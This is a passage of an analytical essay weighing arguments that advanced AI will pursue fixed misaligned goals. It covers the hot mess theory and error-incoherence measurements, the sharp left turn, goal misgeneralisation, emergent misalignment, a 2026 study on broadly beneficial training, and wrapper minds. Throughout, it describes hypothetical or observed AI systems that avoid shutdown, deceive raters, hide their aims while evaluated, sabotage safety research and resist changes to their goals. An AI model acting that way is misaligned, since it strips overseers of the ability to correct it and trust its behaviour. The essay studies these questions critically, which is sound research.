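Millidge's term "noise" implies that there is a signal for the noise to obscure. In the example with normal errors, a plan's error was the difference between its score and its worth to the designers, but an unaligned AI has no reason to care about that difference. The trainee examiner marks a sonnet too high if the chief examiner would have given it less. If there had never been a chief examiner, it's hard to see what "too high" could mean. What the designers call noise in the function would then just be part of the AI's goal, and "noise" and "alien utility" would refer to the same thing.

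Some errors show up even without an outside standard. The machine might imagine a workshop full of wire loops and score it at 80, then build it and score the real thing at 20. A planner that picks the plan with the highest imagined score will tend to score the real outcome lower, for the same reason that the prize essay tends to be one the trainee overmarked. So Millidge can define noise as disagreement among the AI's own judgments, without mentioning the designers.

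But a capable AI could detect and reduce this kind of error, for example by retraining its utility function on the scores it gives to outcomes once it reaches them. Its scores would become more consistent without getting any closer to what the designers meant. An AI like this might behave at first as Millidge expects and later as the commenter expects. The function that counts clips in the image has an advantage here too, because the machine correctly predicts that the camera will show a full warehouse.

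### The hot mess theory

Some evidence about how real systems behave comes from a slightly different debate. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, argued that the usual fears about misaligned AI assume that a superintelligent machine will be *supercoherent*, meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. His own "hot mess theory" is that agents generally behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

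To test it, he recruited acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities that one group ranked as more intelligent were generally the ones that the other group ranked as less coherent, and this was true separately of living creatures, organisations and AI models.

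Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. He reports that the raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question. He also suggests that clever creatures, such as crows, might seem less coherent than simple ones, such as sea anemones, only because we understand fewer of their reasons.

The wording may have added to the confusion. He explained coherence to the raters as how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A LessWrong commenter later pointed out that an entity can be coherent in one of these senses but not in another. Someone with a job, three children and a passion for acrobatics would be hard to describe with one simple goal, but she might never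 undermine herself.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, another commenter suspected a selection effect in the ranking of organisations. Intelligence and coherence both help an organisation become well known, so a list of well-known organisations will leave out most of those that lack both. The two qualities can then look negatively correlated on the list even if they are unrelated in general.

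The longest reply argued that a large enough difference in power can outweigh a large loss of coherence. It accepted the survey's result for the sake of argument and rewrote the essay from the point of view of an amoeba. Amoebas are simple and consistent, while humans are complicated and inconsistent, so by the essay's reasoning amoebas have little to fear from us. But we kill them whenever we pour bleach down a drain, often without knowing they are there.

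Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this. He suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If an AI had ten times a person's raw ability but applied only 30 percent of it coherently, compared with the person's 60 percent, it would still be five times as effective. Another commenter added that developers select for effective ability, so an AI with great raw ability but very little coherence would do badly in training and even worse in the market.

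### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used measurements instead of raters. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the research in summer 2025 through an Anthropic fellowship programme. They gave AI models the same tasks many times and split the models' errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from each other. Average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. The researchers call variance's share of this error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

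Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance. If it says 7 half the time and 11 the other half, its average squared error is 5, with 1 from bias and 4 from variance, and its error-incoherence is 0.8.

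Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included the multiple-choice question sets GPQA and MMLU; SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix problems in real software; and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. Because those answers aren't numerical, they used a version of the split that applies to probabilities.

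On SWE-bench, they counted a test as 1 if the model's code passed it and 0 if it failed. Suppose a model passes a test in 27 of 30 runs. Its error is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, which makes its error-incoherence 0.9. By the same arithmetic, error-incoherence on any single test equals the pass rate. A high figure for a coding task therefore means that most of the model's failures are on tests it passes in other runs, which doesn't imply that it did anything senseless.

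### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust result is that, on every task and for every model, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions generally take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence.

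When the researchers instead told the models to use a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance contributed equally to the error, averaging 32 answers would cut variance's share from 50 percent to about 3 percent. An AI agent can seldom average its actions this way in the real world. For example, it can't send the same email 32 times and average the results.

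Of the study's questions, those about safety come closest to being about goals. In one example, Sonnet 4 had to choose between two answers to a question about being disconnected, and its choice switched almost from one sample to the next. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable, but it still suggests that the model had no settled preference on that question, or at least none that reliably determined its answer.

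Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with model size because variance shrank more slowly than bias. Larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Hägele and colleagues also built a small artificial test of whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a program that descends to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables in steps of fixed length. They then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate the program's steps. Each model had to descend from 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

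As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps. In this test the models always chose their most probable output, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical, and the variance must have come from the different starting points. The experiment is therefore relevant to whether small changes in situation alter what an agent ends up doing, which is closer to Millidge's concern than variation between repeated runs.

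It still isn't his scenario, because the models had learned to imitate a program that was already heading for the right place, and no planner was searching for errors in a learned utility function. None of the other experiments tested his scenario either.

The paper also notes that bias can come from a model's failure to do what training rewards, or from training that rewards the wrong thing. The researchers think the second kind was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, this bias would dominate the error as models improve, because the other parts would shrink towards zero. A very capable model would then pursue the wrong goal quite consistently. The researchers also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, so it reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

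### The critics

In February 2026 a LessWrong writer, RobertM, published *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He first objected to the paper's definition of incoherence. In his example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. He sees no reason to be reassured that such a model won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

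This objection seems right, though limited. Error-incoherence describes the mixture of a model's errors, not their size. It also measures how a model fails to *match a target* that the researchers chose. Premise 3 requires only that an AI *extend a goal*, which it could do with an error-incoherence of 0 or nearly 1.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team then changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper and its accompanying blog post, though the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence". A member of the team also replied that the unwanted goals of RobertM's imaginary model would at least be inconsistent both between copies and over time, and that this would be a much better position to be in.

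The experiments support the claim about copies better than the claim about time. If 30 runs end in 30 different ways, the runs differed from each other, but each might have headed steadily toward its own ending from the start. RobertM also pointed out that an AI hiding its aims would look friendly while researchers were measuring it, and its errors could be as random as any other system's.

He also objected that the original abstract emphasised the settings where larger models had higher error-incoherence, whereas he found that it stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The team answered that two of their three kinds of evidence clearly showed it rising with size, but one of those was the 2023 survey. Their revised post fairly describes the relationship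 as inconsistent.

RobertM's deepest disagreement was about extrapolating to superintelligence. The paper argues that very few of the systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one that does without considerable effort. He replied that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too, and that AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that can carry out long, difficult projects. A member of the team accepted the comparison, agreeing that developers have to work for almost any interesting property, but said that the companies work to reduce errors in general and put no real pressure on the mix of bias and variance in the errors that remain.

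A commenter who found the paper more relevant than RobertM did gave a reason to care about the mixture. An AI that was very good at achieving things but had the wrong objective would keep track of that objective, so it would usually fail in the same way each time. An AI that picked a new objective at random on each run would also need to keep track of its choice, and if it could do that well, it's unclear why its objective would be so unstable between runs. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence against a competent AI with a strange goal. The commenter considered this extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

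Another LessWrong post questioned the result about length. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the multiple-choice format, whatever model was answering. This could well explain some of the multiple-choice results. It's less clear how it would explain the results on software tasks, where the model has no list of options to argue for.

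A third post argued that the measure lumps together three different failures. In the first, the model has the information about what it is supposed to do, but that information loses its influence as thousands of words of other work pile up. In the second, the model never looks for a fact that would have changed its decision, though it could have found it with one question. Only the third is caused by wrong values, which lead the model to choose badly even though it has all the relevant information. The post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see if the failure goes away, and then giving the model an explicit way to request more. Any failures that remained after both steps would be due to the model's values.

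The post reports no results from these tests, but it predicts that forgotten information accounts for most of the variance, especially in long tasks. If so, the variance would be very weak evidence of whether the model's utility function had broken. A model with a better memory would be less erratic and would pursue its goal more steadily, even if that goal were strange.

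## Whether values carry over to new situations as well as abilities do

Premise 2 is that the values engineers try to instil in an AI won't survive a large rise in its abilities, and premise 3 is that the AI will have some goal of its own that does. Millidge thinks nobody has justified treating the instilled values and the AI's own goal so differently. Defenders of the argument do offer a justification, which starts from how abilities carry over to new situations.

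### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares summarised the argument as "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well beyond anything in its training. It wouldn't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon even though natural selection had never selected for skill at rocket engineering. Soares calls this jump in ability the *sharp left turn* and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will fail to generalise along with its abilities.

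An AI could make a sharp left turn by improving itself, as in a FOOM, but it may not need to. Soares points out that humans far outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

He illustrates the prediction with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its engineers train AIs in video games to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The AIs also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the engineers conclude that alignment is easy. Then one of the AIs makes the turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, but its training to accept shutdown doesn't, and the AI starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when that helps.

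Soares explains the difference by comparing general ability to a well that learning systems tend to slide into. Many kinds of task teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting sheep teach the same arithmetic. But an agent can use those lessons for almost any purpose. He calls the purpose a "free parameter" and says that nothing comparably strong pulls it towards what the designers want. The lessons may even undermine the designers' precautions, since an AI that reasons well about how to get things done will notice that being switched off would stop it.

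This is an argument for premise 2. A free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open, like the setting of a thermostat, which always has some value. Soares assumes that a capable AI likewise always has some purpose, which is close to what Millidge denies.

Soares expects AIs to do better and better on tests of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't count their good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He admits that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. Because he discounts this evidence, his claim has to rest mostly on the reasoning behind it.

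### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky set out that reasoning in "AGI Ruin", a list of difficulties he published the same year. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, and those failures help correct it. But if an AI's goal agrees with its designers' goal in every training case and differs elsewhere, no prediction fails and training has nothing to correct.

A later version of the argument uses the example of an AI trained on problems where answers involving logarithms almost always began with the digit 2. It learned to calculate logarithms, but also to expect a 2. When it later has to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it traces the error to a logarithm and tries again without the expectation. It doesn't need an engineer to step in, because an AI that wants a working model of the bridge has its own reason to get the logarithm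 right.

Suppose engineers try to teach an AI to be nice, but their raters give slightly better marks to flattery. The AI ends up valuing things that seem nice and also wanting to make people dependent on it. It may notice this second desire, but the desire doesn't make any of its calculations go wrong. If the AI decides to change, it will judge the change by the values it already has. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new.

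People likewise treat some of their evolved responses as malfunctions in new situations, but not others. A student with exam nerves tries to calm down, because the adrenaline that helped her ancestors escape from tigers now makes it harder to pass. But few people think of using contraception as a malfunction, though it prevents the reproduction that sexual desire evolved to promote.

By the same line of argument, engineers' mistakes do less damage to abilities than to values. If someone accidentally trains a network on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, it will still learn a good deal. Learning to exploit a bug in its training environment may make an AI more persistent and inventive. But a mistake in data meant to teach honesty can teach dishonesty. A well-meaning AI also might not score best in training. If it had something like human sympathy, it might spend time wondering whether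 solving ten million calculus problems helped anyone, and lose out to a more alien AI that just solved them.

In the discussion of *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, a commenter objected that developers also train AIs on people's preferences, so bad values get corrected just as false beliefs do. The reply was that the correction comes from the training signal, which isn't the same as what people want. For example, an AI can get higher ratings by deceiving its raters.

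Developers can look for such failures and fix them, but another commenter argued that whatever they check then becomes the feedback that matters, and that people often can't tell something has gone wrong even in hindsight. For example, a hospital can improve its surgery by counting how many patients recover, but it would have more trouble improving its honesty by counting complaints about lies, because people don't complain about lies they haven't noticed.

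The commenter TurnTrout thought this misunderstood what feedback does. He argued that feedback strengthens some patterns of thought and weakens others, and that the resulting AI needn't care about feedback at all. Human brains learn from reward, but people don't generally devote their lives to maximising it. After further conversation, he agreed that developers can't secure alignment by watching how an AI behaves and adjusting its training unless they also have some theory for interpreting what they see. Someone else was mildly optimistic because people's inconsistencies mostly concern borderline cases, whereas people say quite reliably that they don't want to be killed.

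The contrast between beliefs and goals seems sound, and it supports premise 2. But it applies to every goal, not just the ones that designers choose. If training leaves an AI with a jumble of niceness, flattery and a fondness for calculus, contact with reality won't turn the jumble into a single ranking. Losing resources by trading in circles might push the AI towards consistency, but only about the kinds of thing it trades.

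### What evolution shows

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an animal's success at passing on its genes, directly and through its relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, but no interest in fitness as such. When people became clever enough to understand fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

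Millidge draws a more optimistic lesson from evolution. Humans are one of the most reproductively successful species in history. They tend to care about their children, and even in countries with low birth rates they often want more children than they have. Evolution achieved this without foresight, using the limited information in the genome, and with no control over what each person would experience. Engineers can design an AI's architecture, choose its training data, and test it much more often than once a generation. Soares accepts that engineers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems, but he isn't hopeful about the current proposals.

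*A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* summarises a different objection, from Quintin Pope. For a long time, most of what each person learned was lost when they died. Human abilities grew much faster once learning began to accumulate across generations. Training an AI is more like a single continuous lifetime, so Pope doesn't think a simple trick could produce a comparable jump by saving learning that would otherwise be lost. If he is right, a sudden jump is less likely and engineers will have more chances to correct an AI's values. This is an objection to premise 1, though, and doesn't show that the values would survive a jump if one happened.

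Evolution had no intentions, so it is also unclear whether its target was large families, the survival of human DNA, or something looser that a civilisation of uploaded minds would satisfy. One version of the analogy replaces evolution with an imaginary designer who builds Stone Age humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control pills. Whether she is pleased depends on the goal the storyteller gives her. She would be surprised either way, and developers might worry if their AI surprised them as much.

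The analogy gives less support to premise 3. People have extended their inherited drives to modern life without much difficulty, but not all in the same way. A liking for high viewpoints, which once helped people spot food and danger, leads one person to climb mountains and another to explore video game landscapes. The drive was compatible with both, and it didn't contain a ranking of the two before video games existed.

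### The same-architecture argument

Millidge's main answer to premise 2 is that values and abilities learned by similar networks should generalise about equally far. Such networks improve quite predictably as they grow, and they handle vague concepts well. In 2022 he already thought GPT-3 had a decent grasp of common-sense morality. If the AI misunderstood its examples, developers could give it better ones, even after deployment.

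He accepts that the function might still break very far from its training, or under the planner's search for errors.

Another weakness of the argument is that two networks with the same design can learn very different things from different data. The trainee examiner uses one brain to learn both history and the chief examiner's standards. She can look up the date of a battle if she gets it wrong, but if she wrongly thinks he likes long quotations, she won't find out until he marks another essay, and she may never find out if he retires first.

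Better learning can preserve a mistake. Suppose a trainee examiner learns from essays marked by the chief examiner, who unconsciously gave two extra marks for neat handwriting. The more accurately she learns to predict his marks, the more reliably she will add two marks to neatly written essays he never sees. Her predictions generalise well, but they don't match the standards he meant to apply. Similarly, a network that predicted human raters perfectly would also predict their mistakes.

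The same-architecture argument also counts against Millidge's own conclusion. If learned utility functions generalise about as far as abilities do, an unaligned AI's utility function should too. A machine that still understood engineering after a FOOM would also still have a workable goal, and it wouldn't need an oracle. Millidge could reply that the machine would become confused about engineering and about its goal at about the same time, but this amounts to rejecting premise 1. Anyone who accepts that the AI's abilities hold up in strange situations, and that goals generalise equally well, has accepted most of premise 3.

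### Might values generalise further?

Millidge has since argued that values probably generalise *further* than abilities, not just equally far. One of his reasons is that developers often make a reward model by attaching a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model. If that is enough to score answers, scoring them can't be very hard. Language models' judgements about whether an action is ethical also aren't obviously worse than people's.

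But the small addition relies on what the large model has already learned, and it may be easy to fit a function to the examples without getting other cases right. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, smaller reward models were less reliable than larger ones when a system optimised against them.

Millidge also thinks an AI loses less by being cautious about values than about abilities. If it isn't sure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and will usually do little harm, whereas it has to experiment if it isn't sure how to build something. Treating uncertain outcomes as bad is sensible, but it works only if the AI recognises unfamiliar situations and its designers have succeeded in making it cautious in them.

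He then appeals to the general rule that judging is easier than doing. It is usually easier to check a proof than to find one, and easier to say whether a situation would be good than to bring it about. The rule applies most clearly when the judge already has the right standard. Anyone can check a sudoku solution because the rules determine what counts as correct. An AI has to learn the rules of human values from examples, and the dispute is about whether it will learn the right ones. Judging also gets harder when someone is trying to fool the judge. A commenter on *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* thought it obvious from real contests between deceivers and exposers that the exposers often have no winning strategy.

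He also argues from ordinary life that people's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and very rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. He adds that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much to get it.

These observations seem largely right, but they are about people applying their own preferences. A toddler who refuses an unfamiliar vegetable isn't trying to reproduce anyone else's judgment of it, so she can't be wrong the way an AI can be wrong about its designers' values. If anything, her example supports premise 3, because it suggests that a mind can easily extend its own preferences to things it has never encountered.

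Millidge concludes that an AI will come to understand human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values all the time. Understanding those values doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about them, just as a good confidence trickster knows exactly what his victims want without caring about them. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an AI that acts partly from trained habit and partly by planning.

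The two sides are partly answering different questions. Optimists start with an AI that robustly wants to help people, and they argue that this desire could guide it in situations far outside its experience. For example, most people have no idea how to make a deadlier plague but are firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that opposition from them. Pessimists doubt that the desire would be robust enough to survive once the AI was making its own discoveries, each of which might change how it thinks and what it could do.

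If people approved each step, they could judge each new option as it arose, but they are much less likely to get that chance with an AI that does years of research by itself. Optimists reply that today's AIs learn from philosophy, court judgments and millions of personal stories, which are a far more detailed guide to human values than evolution gave people. Developers can also fix the gaps they find with each new generation of models. This is much more reassuring if abilities rise gradually than if they jump.

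### Matching a target and extending a goal

Much of this depends on the difference between *matching a target*, which aligned values must do, and *extending a goal*, which is all premise 3 requires.

Suppose an AI encounters ten outcomes that its training didn't cover. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to rank them without ties. At most one matches its designers' ranking exactly, but an AI could act consistently on any of them. So a defender can believe both premises without supposing that the AI learned its own goal any better than the one its designers intended.

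Consistency isn't automatic, though. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and an AI that decided each pair separately could do so in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only about one in ten million of these patterns fits a ranking, and all the others contain at least one cycle like the warehouse program's. These figures aren't probabilities, because trained networks don't decide at random, but they show how many patterns the AI's design has to rule out. A scoring function always produces a ranking, but if the AI's preferences come from many separate habits, something has to make them consistent.

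Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that an AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn misaligned goals that it represents internally and that generalise beyond its fine-tuning. Their argument doesn't depend on a utility oracle, because the AI would learn these goals in training, as it learns its other concepts.

This largely answers Millidge's complaint that the argument treats the two goals unequally. But a goal can extend to new situations and still be useless in them. Suppose the trainee examiner gives every sonnet a zero because sonnets don't have footnotes. She can mark every poem consistently, but nobody could use her marks to award a prize. If she instead marked sonnets by the width of their margins, the winner could change with every new edition.

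Millidge describes a similar failure in existing systems. An agent that starts out bad at its task gets very little reward, and its reward model may learn from this that everything is bad. The agent then keeps repeating the bad actions it knows instead of trying one that would work. The reward model of an agent that does consistently well can learn that everything is good, and the agent's performance eventually declines because bad states get high scores too. Developers deal with this by making agents explore and adding some randomness to their actions. Both reward models can score unfamiliar situations, but the scores don't help the agent choose.

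So premise 3 doesn't require an oracle, but it still requires the AI's verdicts to be stable and usable enough to guide a long plan. The claim that abilities generalise further than alignment doesn't establish that the AI will have such verdicts. It explains why the AI might not want what we want, but not why it would want anything definite in a world very unlike its training.

### Evidence from trained systems

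In a well-known early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

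This is a small but clear example of what premise 2 predicts. It also gives premise 3 a little support, because the agents didn't hesitate when the coin moved. But the end of a level was familiar to the agents, and the experiment only separated it from the coin, which had always been there before. A simple habit of running to the right would have produced the same behaviour. We can infer little from this result about what the agents would have done in a level with no end.

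Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code could misbehave in ways unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In this and later studies, models trained this way have given harmful advice, deceived people and sabotaged safety research. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and keeping it aligned, and finds that just adding alignment data to the training mix isn't enough.

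These findings support premise 2, since a little training on one subject can undo good behaviour on many others. But the bad behaviour spread far beyond the training subject, which doesn't fit the idea that values stay confined to the situations where an AI learned them. One explanation is that the training selects a harmful *persona*, a general character that determines how the model behaves elsewhere. That persona needn't amount to a utility function, because a model playing a villain might be unpleasant on every subject without having a settled view about how to use a galaxy's resources.

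In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that would test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 subject areas. They then trained a model with reinforcement learning, using these conversations for 5 percent of the data and standard material for the rest. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, but only on standard material.

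On new conversations of the same kind, the specially trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406. Both were also tested on 53 other evaluations, which covered subjects such as deception, cheating on tasks, and health advice. The specially trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

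The researchers also trained a model whose special conversations were all about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. On coding tasks that can't be done honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, while the comparison model scored 0.136. Another model improved on health evaluations even though its special training included no health or science conversations.

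Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original method produced significant gains on seven. So the improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded, not just on the subjects the model practised.

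A prompt telling the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health and mental-health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The same prompt lowered the specially trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompts that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't made the model resistant to prompts in general.

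In another test, the researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had received the special training, and the other had received no reinforcement learning at all. Both got much worse on medical questions, but the damage spread much less in the model with the special training:

| Evaluation | Fall in score, no reinforcement learning | Fall in score, special training |
|---|---|---|
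| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

This comparison is less informative than the others because ordinary reinforcement learning might also have protected the model. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

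Overall, the study favours Millidge. If trained values were as shallow as Soares suggests, one might expect rewards for good medical conversations to have little effect on cheating in code. But OpenAI was testing its own models, partly with internal evaluations, and the new situations differed in subject while the model's ability stayed about the same. Soares's prediction is about large jumps in ability. To test it more directly, researchers would have to train a model's values, greatly increase its abilities without further training in values, and then see how it behaved.

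The same paper contains a hint about premise 3. The researchers compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. A single underlying factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation. If each model were following one goal everywhere, scores on tests of lying, cheating and scheming might correlate more strongly, though the tests also differ in format and difficulty.

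None of these studies measured whether a misaligned model has consistent preferences, but researchers could do so fairly easily by asking a model Mazeika and colleagues' paired questions before and after inducing emergent misalignment in it. If the model's preferences formed many more cycles afterwards, that would suggest that damaged values tend towards incoherence, as Millidge expects. If its new ranking was different but just as orderly, that would support the commenter who predicted a bizarre but consistent goal.

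## Whether a goal would stay fixed through self-improvement

An AI could have orderly preferences after training and still lose them while modifying itself. Defenders of the argument for catastrophe expect the AI's abilities to rise fast (premise 1) but its utility function to stay the same through every change it makes to itself (premise 4).

### Wrapper minds

In June 2022, five months before Millidge's post, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect this. *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* lists a bundle of assumptions that nostalgebraist kept finding in writing about AI alignment:

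- The AI has a single final goal.
- The goal is a fixed part of the AI's structure, and the AI's own workings will never modify it.
- The AI's outermost process optimises for that goal, or at least the AI behaves as if it did.
- This outer process, the "wrapper", chooses which of the AI's abilities to use and when.
- The abilities pursue subgoals of their own, but nothing they learn can change the final goal.

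Suppose a paperclip maximiser enters chess tournaments to win money for wire. The goal "maximise paperclips" contains no instructions for winning at chess, so the AI needs a separate chess routine. The wrapper, the part of the AI that holds the paperclip goal, decides when to run the routine. If the routine came to prefer elegant endgames, that preference would have no effect on the wrapper.

An agent like this is a *wrapper mind*, which isn't quite the same as an agent with a utility oracle. nostalgebraist cares only whether the AI's preferences are fixed, not whether they are consistent. If an engineer trained a scoring function on examples, froze it, and put a planner around it, the result would be a wrapper mind without an oracle. Another agent might have consistent preferences today and a different, equally consistent set next year, so premise 4 can fail even if premise 3 is true.

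People are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. Our abilities far surpassed those of other apes, but our goals still change over time, and we often welcome the change. Our general abilities, such as planning, work well for whatever goal we have at the moment. nostalgebraist later added that machine learning models generally aren't wrapper minds either. The exceptions are programs like AlphaGo, where engineers deliberately built a search procedure around a neural network, and even there the network plays well without the search.

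In that later post, nostalgebraist describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. Her goals matured as she learned more. A wrapper mind would be more like her at thirty, putting all her skill into the idea of a spaceship she had at eight. She might see that the idea was confused, but she would not want to improve it.

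The answer matters to nostalgebraist because wrapper minds would inevitably be hard to align, whereas an AI more like a person might have moral doubts and listen to arguments.

### Gandhi's pill

The usual reason to expect a fixed goal comes from a thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can see that the pill would make him a murderer.

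*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that is considering switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will probably keep its current goal. More generally, suppose that plan A scores highest on the AI's present utility function U out of all the plans available, and that plan B is what the AI would do with some other function. Then U(B) can't be higher than U(A).

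nostalgebraist accepts this argument but points out that it begins with an agent that already has the wrapper structure. It explains why a wrapper mind would last and doesn't explain why one would arise. A dictator has excellent reasons to stay in power, but they don't tell us how the country came to have a dictator.

The argument also has little to do with what happens in training. One commenter noted that reinforcement learning systems often update their estimate of the utility function without checking whether the update is good according to the old function, since it never would be.

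To keep its goals fixed, even an AI that can choose its own modifications has to know how they would affect those goals. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do to him, but an AI that reorganises its memory to save space might not know whether this will affect its goals. It also can't always tell beforehand which discoveries will change how it thinks. Another commenter wondered whether even a very powerful AI could predict enough of what it would learn to stop the new knowledge from disrupting its goals, and had no answer.

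### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to nostalgebraist that an AI's goals will probably start unstable. He expects training, or the AI's changes to itself, to make them more stable, because an agent that keeps pursuing the same thing tends to have more influence than one whose goals keep changing.

He compares an agent with changing goals to a group of agents fighting over resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will try to chain the werewolf up, find a cure, or brainwash her other self. Or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both would prefer this to Alice repeatedly turning a switch on and the werewolf turning it off again.

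This addresses how a wrapper mind could arise. Neither Alice nor the werewolf needs to start with a stable goal. They disagree about whose goal to keep, but both can see that constantly switching between them is wasteful.

The compromise might be hard to predict, though. We could write it as w × A + (1 − w) × B, where A is Alice's utility function, B is the werewolf's, and w is the weight they agree to give Alice. The werewolf is in charge for only about one night a month, but it could burn the house down then, so it can probably bargain for much more than a thirtieth of the weight. An outsider who knew both utility functions still wouldn't know w, and so wouldn't know what the merged agent would do.

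Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's own story of how a paperclip maximiser might arise, which is similarly untidy. It begins in a research laboratory, with preferences spread across several neural networks that are partly modifying themselves. A utility function forms only at the end, and it might derive from something as trivial as a counter on a chip. The function happens to assign high value to paperclips, though nobody in the story asks for them.

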